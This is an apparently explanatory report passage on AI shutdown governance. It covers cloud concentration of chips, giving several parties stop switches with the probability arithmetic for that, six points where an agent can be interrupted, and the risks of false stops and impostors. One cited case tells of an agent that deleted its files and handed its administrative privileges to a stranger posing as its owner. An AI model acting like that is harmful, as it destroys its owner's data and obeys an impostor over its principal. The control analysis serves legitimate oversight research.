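Some measures make AI easier to stop by giving a few companies more power. Barnett suggests that governments limit direct sales of advanced chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power through the cloud. The chips would stay in large data centres that authorities can find, but small buyers would rely on the chips' owners for access. Barnett also expects AI companies to gain political influence and use it to lobby against restraint. Several of the largest cloud companies develop AI themselves, so this policy could help authorities find the chips while making it harder to overrule the companies that own them.

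One way to reduce the conflict is to keep the instances together but give several parties the ability to stop them. If k independent parties can each stop the whole system, and each would act on a real alarm with probability p, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If three parties can each stop the same machines, and each would independently act half the time, the chance that at least one does so is 87.5 per cent. If each party instead ran a separate copy, the chance that all three copies would stop would be 12.5 per cent. Adding people who can stop the same machines makes a complete stop more likely, but adding operators with their own copies makes it less likely, so a count of "control points" that combines the two groups is misleading.

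Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different companies often control them, and most can stop only part of the activity. Giving an additional party the ability to shut the agent down is effective only if that party controls something every instance depends on, such as the building's power.

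Giving more parties a switch also raises the risk of mistaken or malicious stops. If each of three parties has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly stopping the system in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 3 per cent. Impostors also have more people to imitate. In one case Perez cites, an agent deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The parties would need a secure way to prove who they are. A restart should also require agreement from others besides the operator, because an operator who opposed the stop could otherwise undo it at once.

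Outside parties who held a shutdown switch could also stop an operator that was using the system to gain power over others, but they would offer little protection against a government that could give orders to all of them.
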